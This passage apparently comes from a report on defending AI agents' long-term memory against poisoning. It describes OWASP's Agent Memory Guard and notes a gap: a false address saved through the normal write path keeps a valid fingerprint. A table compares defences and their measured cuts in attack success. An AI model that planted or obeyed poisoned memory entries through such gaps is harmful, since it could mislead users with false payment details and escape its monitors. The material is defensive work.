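Agent Memory Guard is OWASP's open-source reference software for ASI06. According to *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026), it screens every read and write using detectors and a written policy. It also keeps digital fingerprints of entries to detect changes made outside the agent. The fingerprints would expose an intruder's edits to the database, but they would not flag a false address saved through the normal route, because its fingerprint would be valid.

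Kiteworks' *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reports that the tool caught 92.5% of attacks in testing. That figure alone doesn't show how well the tool would handle unfamiliar attacks. It has a wrapper for LangChain chat histories, and developers using LlamaIndex or AutoGen could call it wherever they would call any other check.

### Design choices and their costs

The measured results in this table come from different tests, so they don't rank the defences.

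| Design choice | Effect on exposure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep tool output out of long-term memory | Blocks direct writes from emails and web pages, but not pasted text or prefilled prompts | The agent forgets useful things it read |
| Label sources and carry the labels into summaries | Blocks nothing alone, but supports ranking, quarantine and repair | Extra fields and custom code |
| Quarantine outside claims | Keeps them from other agents until the program promotes them | Slower learning and fewer free-form memories |
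| Ask a person to approve sensitive facts | Stops false payment details if the person verifies them independently | Interruptions, and careless approval if requests are frequent |
| Use AM-Sentry's strictest policy and retrieval screen | Cut successful GhostWriter attacks from about 60% to below 12% on three models and 20% on a fourth | Up to 0.04 on A-MEM's answer score, plus extra model calls |
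| Rank entries by source reliability | Cut split attacks from 52% to 17%, with little effect on direct ones | 0.4 points of clean accuracy |
| Combine checks on writing and reading | Cut all attacks in Gao and colleagues' benchmark from 63% to 11% | 0.6 points of clean accuracy |
| Compare lines of reasoning with A-MemGuard | Catches isolated odd entries, but not single records or a false majority | Extra reasoning for every retrieved entry |
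| Quote memory as data outside the system message | Should weaken planted instructions more than false facts; effect unmeasured | The agent may ignore genuine preferences |
| Expire unverified entries | Limits how long a missed entry can act | Loss of genuine facts |
| Keep versions and logs across sessions | Speeds up investigation without preventing the attack | More storage and more private data to protect |
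| Roll back an entry and its descendants | Removes copies that simple deletion leaves behind | Parent records on every entry, and some good entries withdrawn |
| Restore a snapshot | Removes all later poison from the restored memory | Loss of every genuine memory since the snapshot |
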